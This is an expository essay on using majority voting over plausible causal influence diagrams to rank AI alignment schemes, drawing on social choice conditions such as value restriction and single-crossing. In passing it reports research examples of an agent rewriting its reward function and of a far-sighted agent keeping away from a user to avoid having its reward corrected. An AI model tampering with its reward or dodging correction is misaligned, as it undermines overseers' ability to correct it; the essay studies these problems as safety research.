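# When majority voting over causal diagrams gives a consistent ranking of alignment schemes

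## Ranking alignment schemes when the causal diagram is uncertain

An alignment scheme is a way of training or supervising an AI system so that it does what its designers want. Examples include learning a reward function from human feedback and having two systems debate in front of a human judge. How well a scheme works depends on facts such as what the system can influence, what its overseers can observe and when their feedback arrives. Researchers represent these facts as causal diagrams, and often more than one diagram looks plausible.

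One way to compare schemes under that uncertainty is majority voting. Each plausible diagram yields a ranking of the schemes, and one scheme beats another if it ranks higher in most diagrams. These wins can form a cycle in which a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a, even though each diagram ranks the three consistently. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same problem for human voters in 1785, and later theorists found conditions that rule it out. If the plausible diagrams differ in only one respect, such as the strength of oversight, there is some hope that one of these conditions holds and that the majority gives a usable ranking.

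### Causal influence diagrams

A causal graph has a node for every variable and an arrow wherever one variable directly influences another. A causal influence diagram adds an agent. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define it as a graph whose arrows never form a loop and which has three types of node. Squares are decision nodes, which the agent chooses. Diamonds are utility nodes, which the agent tries to maximize, and no arrow leaves them. Round nodes, usually called chance nodes, represent all other variables. An arrow into a round node or a diamond means causal influence. An arrow into a square, usually dotted, is an information link showing what the agent knows when it chooses. The agent picks a policy, a rule that takes this information and returns a decision, and an optimal policy maximizes the expected sum of the utility nodes.

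*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example in which a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and decides (D) to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse's position (X) matches its decision with probability p = 0.75, and otherwise it slips the other way. Cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The mouse's utility (U) is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if not. The diagram is D → X → U, drawn as a square, a circle and a diamond. Going right succeeds if the mouse lands on the right and the cheese is there, or if it slips left and the cheese is there instead, so the probability of success is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. For going left, it is 0.30. If q is 0.1 instead, the two probabilities swap but the diagram stays the same.

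So the graph alone isn't enough to rank alignment schemes. If there is no path between two nodes, neither can influence the other, but a path only makes influence possible, because the variable at the head of an arrow may not depend on the one at its tail. A ranking also requires the probabilities, so from here on "diagram" means the graph together with its probabilities.

The diamond represents what the agent maximises, which may differ from what its designers care about. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues describe a system that recommends posts. Its designers want clicks from posts that suit each user's interests. They do not want the system to polarise the user so that the clicks become easier to predict. However, the diamond contains only clicks. The designers' value (how good the outcome is for them) must therefore be tracked separately, and a ranking of alignment schemes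 should be based on that value.

### Safety frameworks in diagram form

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind, 2019) puts many of the best-known alignment proposals into this form. It starts from ordinary reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to take actions that bring it reward. At each time step in the diagram, the agent sees the state of the world and picks an action, the state and action together influence the next state, and each state determines a reward.

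In reward modelling, people give feedback on what the agent has done so far, a reward model learns from that feedback, and the agent receives the reward the model assigns. The diagram gains a node for the human's preferences, which the agent never sees, and a feedback node at every step. The reward at step i depends on the current state and on the feedback from steps 1 to i − 1. Because the feedback depends on earlier states and actions, the diagram contains a path from the agent's actions, through the feedback, to its later rewards.

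Current-reward-function optimisation addresses a different problem. A reward function is a program running on a physical machine, and a capable agent might find a way to change it. In the diagram, the reward function has its own node at each step, and the agent can gain by rewriting the function instead of doing the task. To remedy this, the agent simulates possible futures and scores them all with its present reward function. The arrows into later rewards then start from the present function, so a later rewrite no longer affects the score.

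Everitt and colleagues treat debate and several other frameworks the same way, and the diagrams make differences easy to spot. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, where the agent learns what a human wants by watching the human act, rewards depend directly on the human's preferences, whereas in reward modelling the preferences affect rewards through the feedback data. This compares the frameworks' structure but does not rank them from better to worse, and each framework has its own diagram.

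Ranking alignment schemes requires comparing them in the same situation. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes a small grid on which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want only diamonds there, but the reward function initially rewards rocks. Walking past the user corrects the reward function, and stepping on special tiles flips the rewards for rocks and diamonds. Three designs behave as follows in this grid.

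- An ordinary reinforcement learner flips the tiles until rocks and diamonds both pay, and collects both.
- A far-sighted agent scores futures with its current reward function and foresees that a correction would change its later behaviour. It keeps away from the user and collects rocks.
- A naive agent also scores futures with its current reward function, but plans as if it would stay in charge of all later actions. It has no reason to avoid the user, and ends up collecting diamonds as intended.

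Suppose the designers' value is the number of diamonds in the goal area minus the number of rocks. The naive agent then ranks first, the ordinary learner second (its diamonds offset some of its rocks) and the far-sighted agent last. This order follows from the behaviour that Everitt and colleagues report. Voting over diagrams needs this kind of input, a ranking of several schemes in a single situation.

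### Why several diagrams stay plausible

Kenton and colleagues remark that modellers often assume a causal diagram without much justification. Some of the modeller's choices are harmless. For example, merging two variables into one node or splitting one node into two may give a coarser or finer picture of the same facts.

Other choices concern matters of fact. The results about agents that use their current reward function depend on certain arrows being absent from the diagram, such as any arrow from the reward function directly to the state of the world. In the reward-tampering paper, Everitt and colleagues concede that such assumptions will often hold only in part. For example, an agent might change its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate, in which case the function does affect the world. A careful modeller may be unable to tell whether the diagram should include that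 arrow.

People sometimes agree on a causal diagram but disagree about what it represents. *Agent Incentives* proposes a recommender that maximises the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions. According to the published diagram, this system has no incentive to steer how those opinions change. Kenton and colleagues point out that this conclusion depends on where the user model came from. If engineers fitted it to past click data, then a change in how people react to recommendations also changes the predictions, and the system's policy adapts to its own influence on people.

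Experiments can settle some of these disagreements. *Discovering Agents* also considers a system with two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that gives the actor an estimate of its expected reward. A diagram that treats only the critic as an agent wrongly implies that the system does not try to influence the world or its reward. The paper gives an algorithm that recovers the correct diagram from experiments, under assumptions that include agents responding optimally when the experimenter changes their environment. Where someone can run those experiments, incorrect diagrams should be excluded before the vote.

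Observational data alone often do not identify a single causal graph. *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* (2026) warns that methods for learning causal graphs from data commonly return an equivalence class, a set of graphs that imply the same statistical independences, and that readers easily mistake this set for a single graph.

The causal diagram also depends on what overseers can observe, which may be unknown for a system that nobody has built yet. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, note that such diagrams often leave the developers implicit, although developers too can observe only some of the variables. In their example, an AI system answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. The developers have no measurements of sunshine, so their feedback cannot depend on it directly, and the diagram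 has no arrow from sunshine to the utility node.

### Families that vary along one parameter

We can extend the example of Friedl and colleagues by supposing that the weather developers can look at the sky on a fraction θ of days. At θ = 0 we have the original diagram, with no arrow from sunshine to the utility. At θ = 1 the feedback always reflects the true answer. Varying θ from 0 to 1 gives a family of diagrams, meaning a set of diagrams of the same situation that differ only in the value of a parameter.

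The parameter may be a probability inside a fixed graph, like the mouse's q, or the strength of an arrow, where zero strength means no arrow. It may also be a delay. In the reward-modelling diagram, the reward at step i uses feedback up to step i − 1. If it instead uses feedback only up to step i − k, each delay k gives a different diagram. Someone who is unsure only of k therefore has a family of plausible diagrams.

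A diagram used to rank several schemes must also be able to represent each of them. The set-up here, which is derived rather than taken from a source, divides the diagram into two parts. The scheme determines the part that the designers control, such as which quantity the utility node contains and which feedback enters it. The other part describes the world, including θ, and is the same for every scheme.

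### Majority voting and the Condorcet cycle

With a list of schemes and a family of diagrams in hand, the procedure is mechanical. For scheme x and parameter value θ, insert the scheme into the diagram, find the policy that is optimal for the agent, and compute the expected outcome by the designers' lights. Call the result V(x, θ). Sorting the schemes by V gives one ranking per diagram, and the list of all these rankings is the profile. Each diagram also carries a weight for how plausible it is, and the weights sum to 1. Scheme x stands above scheme y in the majority relation when the diagrams with V(x, θ) > V(y, θ) hold more than half the weight. (Ties in V are a nuisance; assume for now that there are none.)

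An alternative is to average V over the diagrams, which can never produce a cycle. But averaging requires a unit of value to mean the same thing in every diagram, while the majority relation uses only the order in which each diagram ranks the schemes.

The price of using only the order is the Condorcet cycle. Take three equally weighted diagrams that rank three schemes as follows, in the standard example that Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022), in *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice*, use for human voters:

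| | Diagram 1 | Diagram 2 | Diagram 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | a | b | c |
| Middle | b | c | a |
| Worst | c | a | b |

Diagrams 1 and 3 rank a above b, diagrams 1 and 2 rank b above c, and diagrams 2 and 3 rank c above a. Whichever scheme the designers pick, two of the three diagrams rank some other scheme above it. Comparing the schemes one after another doesn't help, because the scheme compared last always wins. If the designers compare a with b and then the winner with c, c wins. If they compare b with c and then the winner with a, a wins.

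Cycles of this kind also occur when the voters are not people. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) treat performance metrics as voters that rank language models, using test results in 57 academic subjects. In formal logic, accuracy ranks GPT-4 first, then Qwen1.5, then GPT-3.5. Speed gives the order Qwen1.5, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, and brevity of output gives GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Qwen1.5. These rankings have the same pattern as the table above. Searching over triples of metrics, they found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects. With 23 models to choose from, the search had many chances to find a cycle, so the count is better evidence that cycles are easy to find than that any given comparison is likely to contain one.

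### Arrow's theorem and the way around it

Kenneth Arrow's theorem applies to rules that combine a finite list of voters' rankings of three or more options. If such a rule accepts every possible list, always returns a consistent overall ranking, respects unanimity, and decides each pair of options solely from how the voters rank that pair, then it gives one voter the power of a dictator.

Majority voting does well on most of these demands. It respects unanimity, decides each pair separately, and has no dictator as long as the possible lists are varied enough that no voter is always on the winning side. It fails because some lists produce cycles. A domain restriction, which limits the rankings that may occur together, can prevent this by excluding those lists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives a simple case in which more than half of the voters always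 share one ranking, so the majority relation is that ranking. The survey by Elkind and colleagues covers less demanding restrictions, including single-peaked, single-crossing and value-restricted profiles.

Arrow required a voting rule to handle every possible list of rankings because he wanted the rule chosen before anyone knows what the voters prefer. That reason is weaker when the voters are causal diagrams rather than people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts the philosopher Susan Hurley's argument that a moral value, used as a criterion, can rank given options in only one way. The same is true of a diagram, whose ranking follows from its arrows and numbers. Arrow's theorem therefore does not rule out a majority vote over one particular family of diagrams. The cycle is still possible, because a single bad list of rankings is enough to produce it.

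Three schemes allow six strict rankings, so three diagrams can produce 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 profiles. A majority cycle appears only if the three rankings are abc, bca and cab in some order, or their reversals cba, acb and bac in some order. That makes 12 profiles, or about 5.6 percent. This would be the chance of a cycle if the rankings were independent and uniformly random. Rankings within a family are not independent, because two diagrams with nearly the same θ are nearly the same model, and their rankings will mostly agree. Whether this similarity rules out all 12 cyclic profiles depends on how V changes with θ.

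No published work seems to have applied domain restrictions to families of causal influence diagrams. *Beyond Arrow* comes closest, treating metrics as voters and language models as options, but it contains no causal diagrams. The theorems about rankings come from social choice theory, and the diagrams come from AI safety research. The steps that connect the two are derivations and are labeled as such.

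## Conditions on rankings that rule out majority cycles

If the number of diagrams is odd, all diagrams carry equal weight, and no diagram ties two schemes, then every pair of schemes has a winner, which more than half of the diagrams rank higher.

Any two majorities overlap, so if more than half of the diagrams rank a above b and more than half rank b above c, at least one diagram does both. We only need to check for cycles among three schemes. Suppose a beats b, b beats c, c beats d and d beats a. Either c beats a, which gives a cycle of a, b and c, or a beats c, which gives a cycle of a, c and d. Repeating this step reduces any longer cycle to one with three schemes.

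### Value restriction

In a cycle where a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, some diagram belongs to both the majority for a over b and the majority for b over c, so it ranks the three schemes abc. By the same reasoning, some diagram ranks them bca and another ranks them cab. A cycle therefore requires all three rankings, and across them each scheme comes first once, second once and last once.

The economist Amartya Sen turned this observation into a condition in 1966. A profile is value-restricted if, among any three schemes, at least one is never ranked first, never ranked second, or never ranked last of the three. Such a profile cannot contain all three of abc, bca and cab, or all three of their reversals, so the majority relation has no cycle.

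Value restriction excludes nothing beyond these two trios. Elkind and colleagues give the argument. Suppose each of three schemes takes every place in some diagram, and suppose the ranking abc is missing. Since a comes first somewhere, acb must occur. Since b comes second somewhere, cba must occur, and since c comes last somewhere, bac must occur. But acb, cba and bac are one of the cyclic trios. (If no ranking is missing, both trios are there.)

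### When a consistent majority requires value restriction

A profile can have a consistent majority ranking without being value-restricted, as when more than half of the diagrams share one ranking. Suppose only the rankings abc, bca and cab occur. Scheme a loses to b only if more than half of the diagrams give bca, b loses to c only if more than half give cab, and c loses to a only if more than half give abc. A cycle therefore arises exactly when each ranking has less than half of the diagrams. If eleven diagrams split 6, 3 and 2 among abc, bca and cab, the majority ranking is abc, but a split of 5, 3 and 3 produces a cycle.

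Value restriction becomes necessary for ruling out cycles if we fix only a set of permitted rankings and let each diagram have any ranking from the set, as Sen and Prasanta Pattanaik showed in 1969. Suppose the set contains abc, bca and cab, and there are 2s + 3 diagrams. If s + 1 diagrams have abc, another s + 1 have bca, and the last one has cab, then no ranking is held by half the diagrams, and the majority prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a.

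This matters for alignment schemes because the weights are often the weakest part of the model. A modeller may know which values of θ are possible, and so which rankings can occur, but have little idea how plausible each value is. As Elkind and colleagues note, a profile must be value-restricted if its majority relation stays consistent however many diagrams give each ranking. The modeller therefore needs value restriction unless the weights are well supported, in which case they can count the majorities directly.

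New evidence can also create a cycle in a profile that is consistent only because of how many diagrams give each ranking. If experiments rule out two of the six abc diagrams in the 6–3–2 split, the split becomes 4–3–2 and a cycle appears. Removing diagrams or schemes from a value-restricted profile never creates a cycle, because it adds no new rankings.

Checking value restriction directly means examining every set of three schemes, and ten schemes form 120 such sets. This is feasible, but it gives no reason to expect a family of diagrams to satisfy the condition. Single-peakedness and single-crossing are stronger conditions that come from a recognisable structure in the problem.

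### Single-peakedness puts the schemes on a line

Suppose the schemes differ only in what share of an AI system's actions a human reviews: none, 10 percent, 30 percent, 60 percent or all of them. More review catches more mistakes but slows the system down. Each diagram might then have one best amount of review, with the designers' value falling steadily on either side of it. If so, the profile is single-peaked. A diagram under which 30 percent ranked first, full review second and 60 percent third would break this pattern.

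Duncan Black introduced the condition in 1948 for committees voting on a numerical quantity. It implies value restriction because, among any three schemes, the one in the middle of the line never comes last. If a diagram's top-ranked scheme is the middle one or lies to the left of it, the diagram ranks the middle scheme above the right-hand one. Otherwise, it ranks the middle scheme above the left-hand one.

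The scheme ranked last must be at one end of the line, and the scheme ranked second-to-last must be at one end of what remains after the last is removed. The same holds for each higher place, so every place except first can be filled in two ways, and n schemes allow 2^(n−1) rankings. The five levels of review allow 16 of the 120 possible rankings.

If the diagrams are ordered from left to right by the position of their top-ranked schemes, the winner is the top-ranked scheme of the middle diagram. Any rival to its left loses, because the middle diagram and every diagram after it rank the rival lower, and together they form a majority. The same argument, with left and right swapped, applies to any rival to its right.

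The rest of the middle diagram's ranking may differ from the majority's. Elkind and colleagues give the example rankings abcd, bcda and cbad, with the schemes on the line a, b, c, d. The majority ranking is bcad, which none of the three diagrams has. This ranking is still single-peaked on the same line, and they prove that this always holds for an odd number of voters.

Majorities also remain consistent if each set of three schemes has its own line, because one of the three still never comes last. This broader condition goes back to Kenneth Arrow. For nine options, *Arrow's single peaked domains, richness, and domains for plurality* (Markström, Riis and Zhou, 2024) counts 1,066,496 essentially different sets of rankings that satisfy the condition and cannot be enlarged without breaking it, and Black's version accounts for one of them.

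Both versions concern how the schemes relate to each other. That suits schemes that differ only in the value of one parameter, but reward modelling, debate and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning have no obvious order. Varying θ does not give them one, because θ is a property of the diagrams, not of the schemes.

### Single-crossing puts the diagrams on a line

A profile is single-crossing if the diagrams can be ordered so that any two schemes swap places in the rankings at most once along the order. The idea comes from work on income tax by James Mirrlees and Kevin Roberts in the 1970s. There, voters are ordered by a single number, their income. If one voter prefers a higher tax rate to a lower one, every poorer voter should prefer it too, since poorer voters gain more from redistribution.

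Each diagram in a family is indexed by a number, θ. For each scheme x, the designers' value V(x, θ) traces a curve as θ varies. If no two curves cross more than once, the profile is single-crossing in the order of θ. This is guaranteed if, for every pair of schemes x and y, the gap V(x, θ) − V(y, θ) only rises or only falls as θ increases, because such a gap can change sign at most once.

Single-crossing rules out majority cycles and also makes the majority ranking the same as the ranking of the median diagram, the one in the middle of the order. Any two schemes x and y swap at most once along the order, so the diagrams that rank x above y form an unbroken run from one end, and those that rank y above x form a run from the other. The longer run holds more than half of the diagrams, so it includes the median diagram. The median diagram therefore ranks every pair as the majority does. Paul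 Rothstein published this theorem in 1991, and it also holds when the diagrams form a branching tree instead of a line.

In an example with invented numbers, scheme a's value falls as θ grows (V = 9 − 8θ), scheme c's value rises (V = 8θ), and scheme b's value is always 2.

| θ | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a | 8.2 | 6.6 | 5.0 | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| Value of b | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
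| Value of c | 0.8 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 5.6 | 7.2 |
| Ranking | abc | acb | acb | cab | cba |

From left to right, b and c swap first, then a and c, then a and b, and no pair swaps back. The median diagram has θ = 0.5 and ranks the schemes acb. Pairwise majority voting gives the same ranking, because a beats c in three of the five diagrams, and a and c each beat b in four.

Once single-crossing in the order of θ is established, anyone comparing alignment schemes can solve the median diagram and ignore the rest. They need not agree on the exact values of θ at the extremes, because changing the largest θ from 0.9 to 0.99 does not change the median. The scale of θ does not matter either, because measuring oversight by θ² instead of θ keeps the diagrams in the same order.

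But the diagrams have to be in the right order. Suppose two curves cross twice, so that five diagrams in order of θ have the rankings abc, abc, acb, abc and abc. The diagram with the median θ ranks c above b, but the other four rank b above c. This profile is still single-crossing, because the definition allows any order of the diagrams, and moving the acb diagram to one end removes the second swap. The median in the new order is an abc diagram. So a modeller who relies on the median θ must show that each pair of curves crosses at most once along θ. When all the rankings are different, at most one order and its reverse make the profile single-crossing.

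The median result has a near-converse. According to *Condorcet Domains* (Puppe and Slinko, 2025), a monograph on sets of rankings that never produce majority cycles, if every odd-sized profile drawn from a set of rankings contains at least one voter with the majority ranking, then the set must be single-crossing, apart from one special type with exactly four rankings. One set of this type is abc, acb, bca and cba, where two separate questions determine the ranking: whether a comes first or last, and whether b is above c.

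### How the conditions overlap

Every single-crossing profile is value-restricted. Consider abc, bca and cab again. Any two of them agree on the order of a pair of schemes that the third reverses. For instance, abc and bca both have b above c, while cab has c above b. So whichever ranking we place between the other two, some pair swaps and then swaps back, which means the three cannot all occur in a single-crossing profile.

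With three schemes, a value-restricted set of rankings must leave out at least one ranking from each of the two cyclic trios, so it can contain at most four of the six possible rankings. Puppe and Slinko show that there are only three such sets of four, apart from those that differ only by renaming the schemes.

| Permitted rankings | Restriction | Single-peaked? | Single-crossing? |
|---|---|---|---|
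| abc, bac, bca, cba | b never last | Yes | Yes |
| abc, acb, cab, cba | b never first | No | Yes |
| abc, acb, bca, cba | a never second | No | No |

The rankings in the middle row come from the numerical example. They are not single-peaked because a, b and c each come last in at least one ranking, so none of them can be the middle of a line. A compromise scheme that is never best but often beats one of its rivals is enough to produce this pattern.

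Rankings can also be single-peaked without being single-crossing, but this needs four schemes. The rankings abcd, abdc, bacd and badc are all single-peaked on the line c, b, a, d. To be single-crossing, they would have to be ordered so that the two with a above b are together at one end, and so are the two with c above d. These two pairs share only abcd, so no order meets both conditions. In a family of diagrams, this would happen if one uncertain fact determined whether a ranks above b and an unrelated one determined whether c ranks above d.

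Elkind and colleagues prove that if every scheme is ranked first in at least one diagram, a single-crossing profile is also single-peaked, with the schemes arranged along the line in the first diagram's order. If the profile were not single-peaked on that line, there would be three schemes that the first diagram ranks x above y above z, and a later diagram that ranks y below both x and z. Some diagram also ranks y first. If it comes before the diagram that ranks y below the other two, x and y swap twice. If it comes after, y and z swap twice. Both cases contradict single-crossing, which allows each pair to swap at most once.

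Designers who have a single-crossing family and care only about the winner can therefore drop every scheme that no diagram ranks first. The winner stays because the median diagram ranks it first, and the rankings of the remaining schemes are both single-crossing and single-peaked.

The conditions differ considerably in how many rankings they allow. In a single-crossing order, each new ranking must swap at least one pair of schemes that has not swapped before. Since n schemes form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, at most n(n − 1)/2 + 1 rankings can occur. The figures for value restriction come from a long search by mathematicians. For eight schemes, Puppe and Slinko report that a 2024 computational study found 224 rankings, two more than the best earlier construction.

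| Schemes | All rankings | Largest value-restricted set | Largest single-peaked set | Largest single-crossing set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 24 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| 5 | 120 | 20 | 16 | 11 |
| 6 | 720 | 45 | 32 | 16 |
| 7 | 5,040 | 100 | 64 | 22 |
| 8 | 40,320 | 224 | 128 | 29 |

With eight schemes, single-crossing allows fewer than one in a thousand of the possible rankings. This is less restrictive than it sounds when the rankings depend on one parameter θ, because eight curves that cross pairwise at most once produce no more than 29 rankings, however finely we divide θ. The hard part is showing that each pair crosses at most once.

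### Schemes that fall into groups

The remaining row of the table of three-scheme sets, where scheme a never comes second, belongs to a different structure, group-separability, which Ken-ichi Inada described in 1964. A profile is group-separable if any set of two or more schemes can be split into two groups so that each diagram ranks one whole group above the other. The higher group may differ between diagrams.

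Suppose two schemes rely on human judgement and two rely on automated checks. If each diagram makes one type of supervision clearly more reliable, it ranks both schemes of that type above both of the other type. The order within each type can go either way. A diagram that placed an automated scheme between the two human ones would violate the condition.

The first split that divides any three schemes leaves one on its own, and that scheme never comes second among the three, so group-separable profiles are value-restricted. The majority ranking can be built by taking a majority vote on which of the two large groups goes on top, then doing the same inside each group until every group has one scheme. Exactly one split separates any given pair of schemes, so the majority on that split is also the majority on the pair. There are n − 1 splits with two possible results each, which allows 2^(n−1)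 rankings, as many as single-peakedness does.

Unlike single-crossing, group separability doesn't limit how often schemes swap places as θ rises. But whenever the two groups swap, every scheme in one must pass every scheme in the other at the same value of θ. If V changes continuously and at least one group has two or more schemes, all the curves involved must meet at a single point, which would be an unlikely coincidence. Group separability fits more naturally with families in which V jumps, so that a small change in θ can lift a whole group over another. This argument about curves is a derivation, not a result from the voting literature.

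### Even numbers and unequal weights

With an even number of diagrams, a pair of schemes can split them equally. Elkind and colleagues give an example with four voters, two of whom rank the options b, a, c and two c, b, a. These rankings are both single-peaked and single-crossing. Options a and c tie, and so do b and c, yet all four voters rank b above a. So if we read a tie as "equally good", the majority ranking can be inconsistent.

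Outright wins cannot form a cycle in a value-restricted profile with an even number of diagrams. Puppe and Slinko show this by adding one more diagram, with a ranking that the set already permits. Each win in the even-sized profile is by at least two diagrams, so it survives the addition by at least one. Any cycle of wins would therefore persist in an odd-sized profile from the same set, which value restriction makes impossible.

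Elkind and colleagues state their results on the majority relation for voters who count equally, but plausibility weights are rarely equal. The proofs extend to unequal weights because two sets of diagrams that each hold more than half of the total weight must overlap. Otherwise, their combined weight would exceed the total. The argument about abc, bca and cab therefore works for any weights. If no pair of schemes splits the weight exactly in half, a value-restricted profile gives a complete and consistent majority ranking.

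When the diagrams in a single-crossing family are weighted, the median diagram is the one with at most half of the weight on either side. If the five diagrams in the numerical example have weights of 0.10, 0.10, 0.20, 0.35 and 0.25, the first three add up to 0.40 and the first four to 0.75, so the median is now the diagram with θ = 0.7, which ranks the schemes cab. The diagrams that rank c above a have a combined weight of 0.60, so the weighted majority also ranks c above a. If the weight on one side is exactly half, there are two median diagrams, and the majority relation ranks one scheme above another only when both medians do.

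If θ is continuous and each pair of curves crosses at most once, the crossings divide the range of θ into at most n(n − 1)/2 + 1 intervals, each with a constant ranking. Each interval can be treated as one diagram, weighted by the probability that θ falls inside it.

### Ties within a diagram

A single diagram may also give two schemes exactly the same value, and this is likely to be common. For example, if overseers never look at what a system does, two schemes that differ only in how they use the overseers' feedback lead to the same behaviour, so they have the same V. The diagram then yields a weak order, which is a ranking that allows ties. Below, brackets mark ties, so a(bc) means a is first and b and c share second place.

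The usual guarantees can fail for weak orders, which allow ties. In an example by Peter Fishburn that Elkind and colleagues reproduce, five voters have the rankings bac, cba, cba, a(bc) and a(bc). If we break the ties suitably, all five are single-peaked on the line a, b, c. Three of the five voters rank b above a, and three rank a above c, but only one ranks b above c, while two rank c above b. If we count only the voters who rank one of b and c above the other, c beats b and there is a cycle. If a win requires more than half of all voters, neither b nor c beats the other, so there is no cycle. The relation is still not transitive, because b beats a and a beats c but b does not beat c.

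Puppe and Slinko identify which ties can be allowed without creating majority cycles when all single-peaked rankings without ties are also allowed. At most two schemes may share a place, and every way of breaking the ties must give a single-peaked ranking. On the line a, b, c, the ranking b(ac), which ties a and c below b, qualifies because both bac and bca are single-peaked. The ranking a(bc) does not, because breaking the tie could give acb, which puts the middle scheme last and so is not single-peaked.

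When diagrams can tie schemes, whether the median argument works for a single-crossing family depends on where the ties fall. It still works for an odd number of equally weighted diagrams if, for any two schemes x and y, the diagrams that rank x above y come first in the order, then any that tie them, then those that rank y above x. (If the schemes never change places, the order may also start or end with the ties.) If a majority ranks x above y, those diagrams form an unbroken run from one end of the order, so they include the median. Conversely, if the median diagram ranks x above y, so does every diagram on one side of it, and together they make a majority. The median diagram's ranking is therefore the majority relation, including any ties. This is another derived step.

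A problem arises when two schemes are tied at one end of the order and then change places further along. Puppe and Slinko discuss the rankings (ab)c, a(bc) and cba. In this order, a and b start level, then a moves ahead, then b does. The median diagram ranks a above b, but the other two do not. A majority ranks a above c, but there is no majority either way between b and a or between b and c. A family could follow this pattern if two schemes were identical without oversight, one gained more from a little oversight, and the other gained more from a lot.

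## Oversight strength as a probability in a fixed diagram

The simplest family keeps every node and arrow in place and changes one number. Suppose a human reviewer is meant to stop an AI system's harmful actions, and the diagram has a round node for whether the review works on a given task. Let θ be the probability that the review fails. One modeller may put θ at 0.1 and another at 0.5, and schemes that rely on the reviewer look much better to the first than to the second. Whether majority voting over such diagrams can produce a cycle depends on the shape of the curves V(x, θ), which are often straight lines.

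### Why one probability gives a straight line

Decision analysts vary the numbers in a model to find out which affect the choice. Bhattacharjya and Shachter (2012), in *Sensitivity analysis in decision circuits*, do this for influence diagrams, the older decision-analysis version of the diagrams used here. They assume that the parameter being varied belongs to only one variable and that every other parameter stays fixed. The expected utility of a fixed strategy is then linear in that parameter.

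This follows from how a diagram assigns probabilities. Every variable has a table that gives the probability of each of its values, depending on the variables that point to it. To compute an expected utility, we multiply the utility of each combination of values by its probability and add up the results. The probability of a combination is a product with exactly one entry from each table. If θ appears in only one table, no product contains it twice, so the total has the form α + βθ. The total is still linear if θ appears in several rows of that table, because each combination uses only one row. For example, the review might fail with probability θ on long tasks and θ/2 on short ones.

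The mouse on the icy floor is a simple example. With p fixed at 0.75, going right succeeds with probability 0.25 + 0.5q and going left with probability 0.75 − 0.5q. The two probabilities are equal only at q = 0.5.

In Bhattacharjya and Shachter's example, a friend can pay for a weather report before deciding whether to carry an umbrella. She puts the chance of sun at 0.6, and her best strategy is to buy the report and carry the umbrella if it predicts rain. This strategy stays best for any chance of sun between 0.44 and 0.84. Outside that range, she does better to decide without the report. The range has no gaps because each strategy's expected utility is a straight line when plotted against the chance of sun. Because the friend dislikes risk, the lines become curves when the plot shows dollars instead of utility, but the strategies keep the same order at every point.

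Carrying this over to alignment schemes takes a short derivation. Suppose that under each scheme the AI system follows the same policy at every θ, and that θ is the same number in the same table for every scheme. The designers' value also depends only on how the variables turn out, so its expectation is linear too:

V(x, θ) = (1 − θ) × (value of x when the review works) + θ × (value of x when it fails).

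The gap between two schemes is the difference of two linear functions of θ, so it is also linear. Unless the schemes always tie, the gap is zero for at most one value of θ. The profile is therefore single-crossing in the order of θ, which means that majority preference cannot cycle and the majority ranking is the median diagram's ranking.

The derivation above depends on the policy staying fixed as θ varies. In *Three new sensitivity analysis methods for influence diagrams* (2012), Bhattacharjya and Shachter use Ronald Howard's term "open-loop" for this kind of analysis, and "closed-loop" for analysis in which the decision maker chooses again at each parameter value. If an agent changes its behaviour when θ passes some threshold, V can jump. The next section deals with that case.

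Designers may also want to compare schemes after an observation, such as a month without alarms. As *Sensitivity analysis beyond linearity* (2019) explains, a conditional probability is a ratio of linear functions, so V is no longer a line. If the observation is equally likely under every scheme, all the ratios share one denominator. The sign of each gap then depends only on a linear numerator, so two schemes still swap places at most once. If a stricter scheme sets off more alarms, the denominators differ, the numerator of the gap can contain θ², and two schemes may swap places twice.

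### Three schemes and a review that may fail

The following example uses invented numbers. Scheme a gives the AI system wide powers and relies on the reviewer to catch mistakes, scheme b gives it fewer powers, and scheme c allows it only to offer advice.

| Scheme | Value if the review works | Value if it fails | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | −2 | 10 − 12θ |
| b | 8 | 2 | 8 − 6θ |
| c | 5 | 4 | 5 − θ |

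Lines a and b cross at θ = 1/3, a and c at 5/11, and b and c at 3/5. As θ rises from 0 to 1, the ranking therefore runs through abc, bac, bca and cba. Take five equally plausible diagrams:

| θ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a | 8.8 | 7.6 | 5.2 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| Value of b | 7.4 | 6.8 | 5.6 | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| Value of c | 4.9 | 4.8 | 4.6 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Ranking | abc | abc | bac | bca | cba |

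Scheme b beats a in three diagrams and c in four, and a beats c in three. The majority ranking is bac, which is also the ranking at the median, θ = 0.4. (Averaging V over the diagrams would use the mean of θ instead, which happens to be 0.4 here as well.)

These rankings are also single-peaked on the line a, b, c, but that depends on how good the compromise scheme is. Suppose b is worth only 6 − 6θ. It now overtakes a at θ = 2/3 and falls behind c at θ = 1/5, and the rankings run through abc, acb, cab and cba. With b never first, these are the same four rankings as in the earlier numerical example, which are single-crossing but not single-peaked. At θ = 0.4 the ranking is acb, and the majority agrees: a beats c in three of the five diagrams and b in four, while c beats b in three. (The diagram with θ = 0.2 ties b and c, which does no harm here.)

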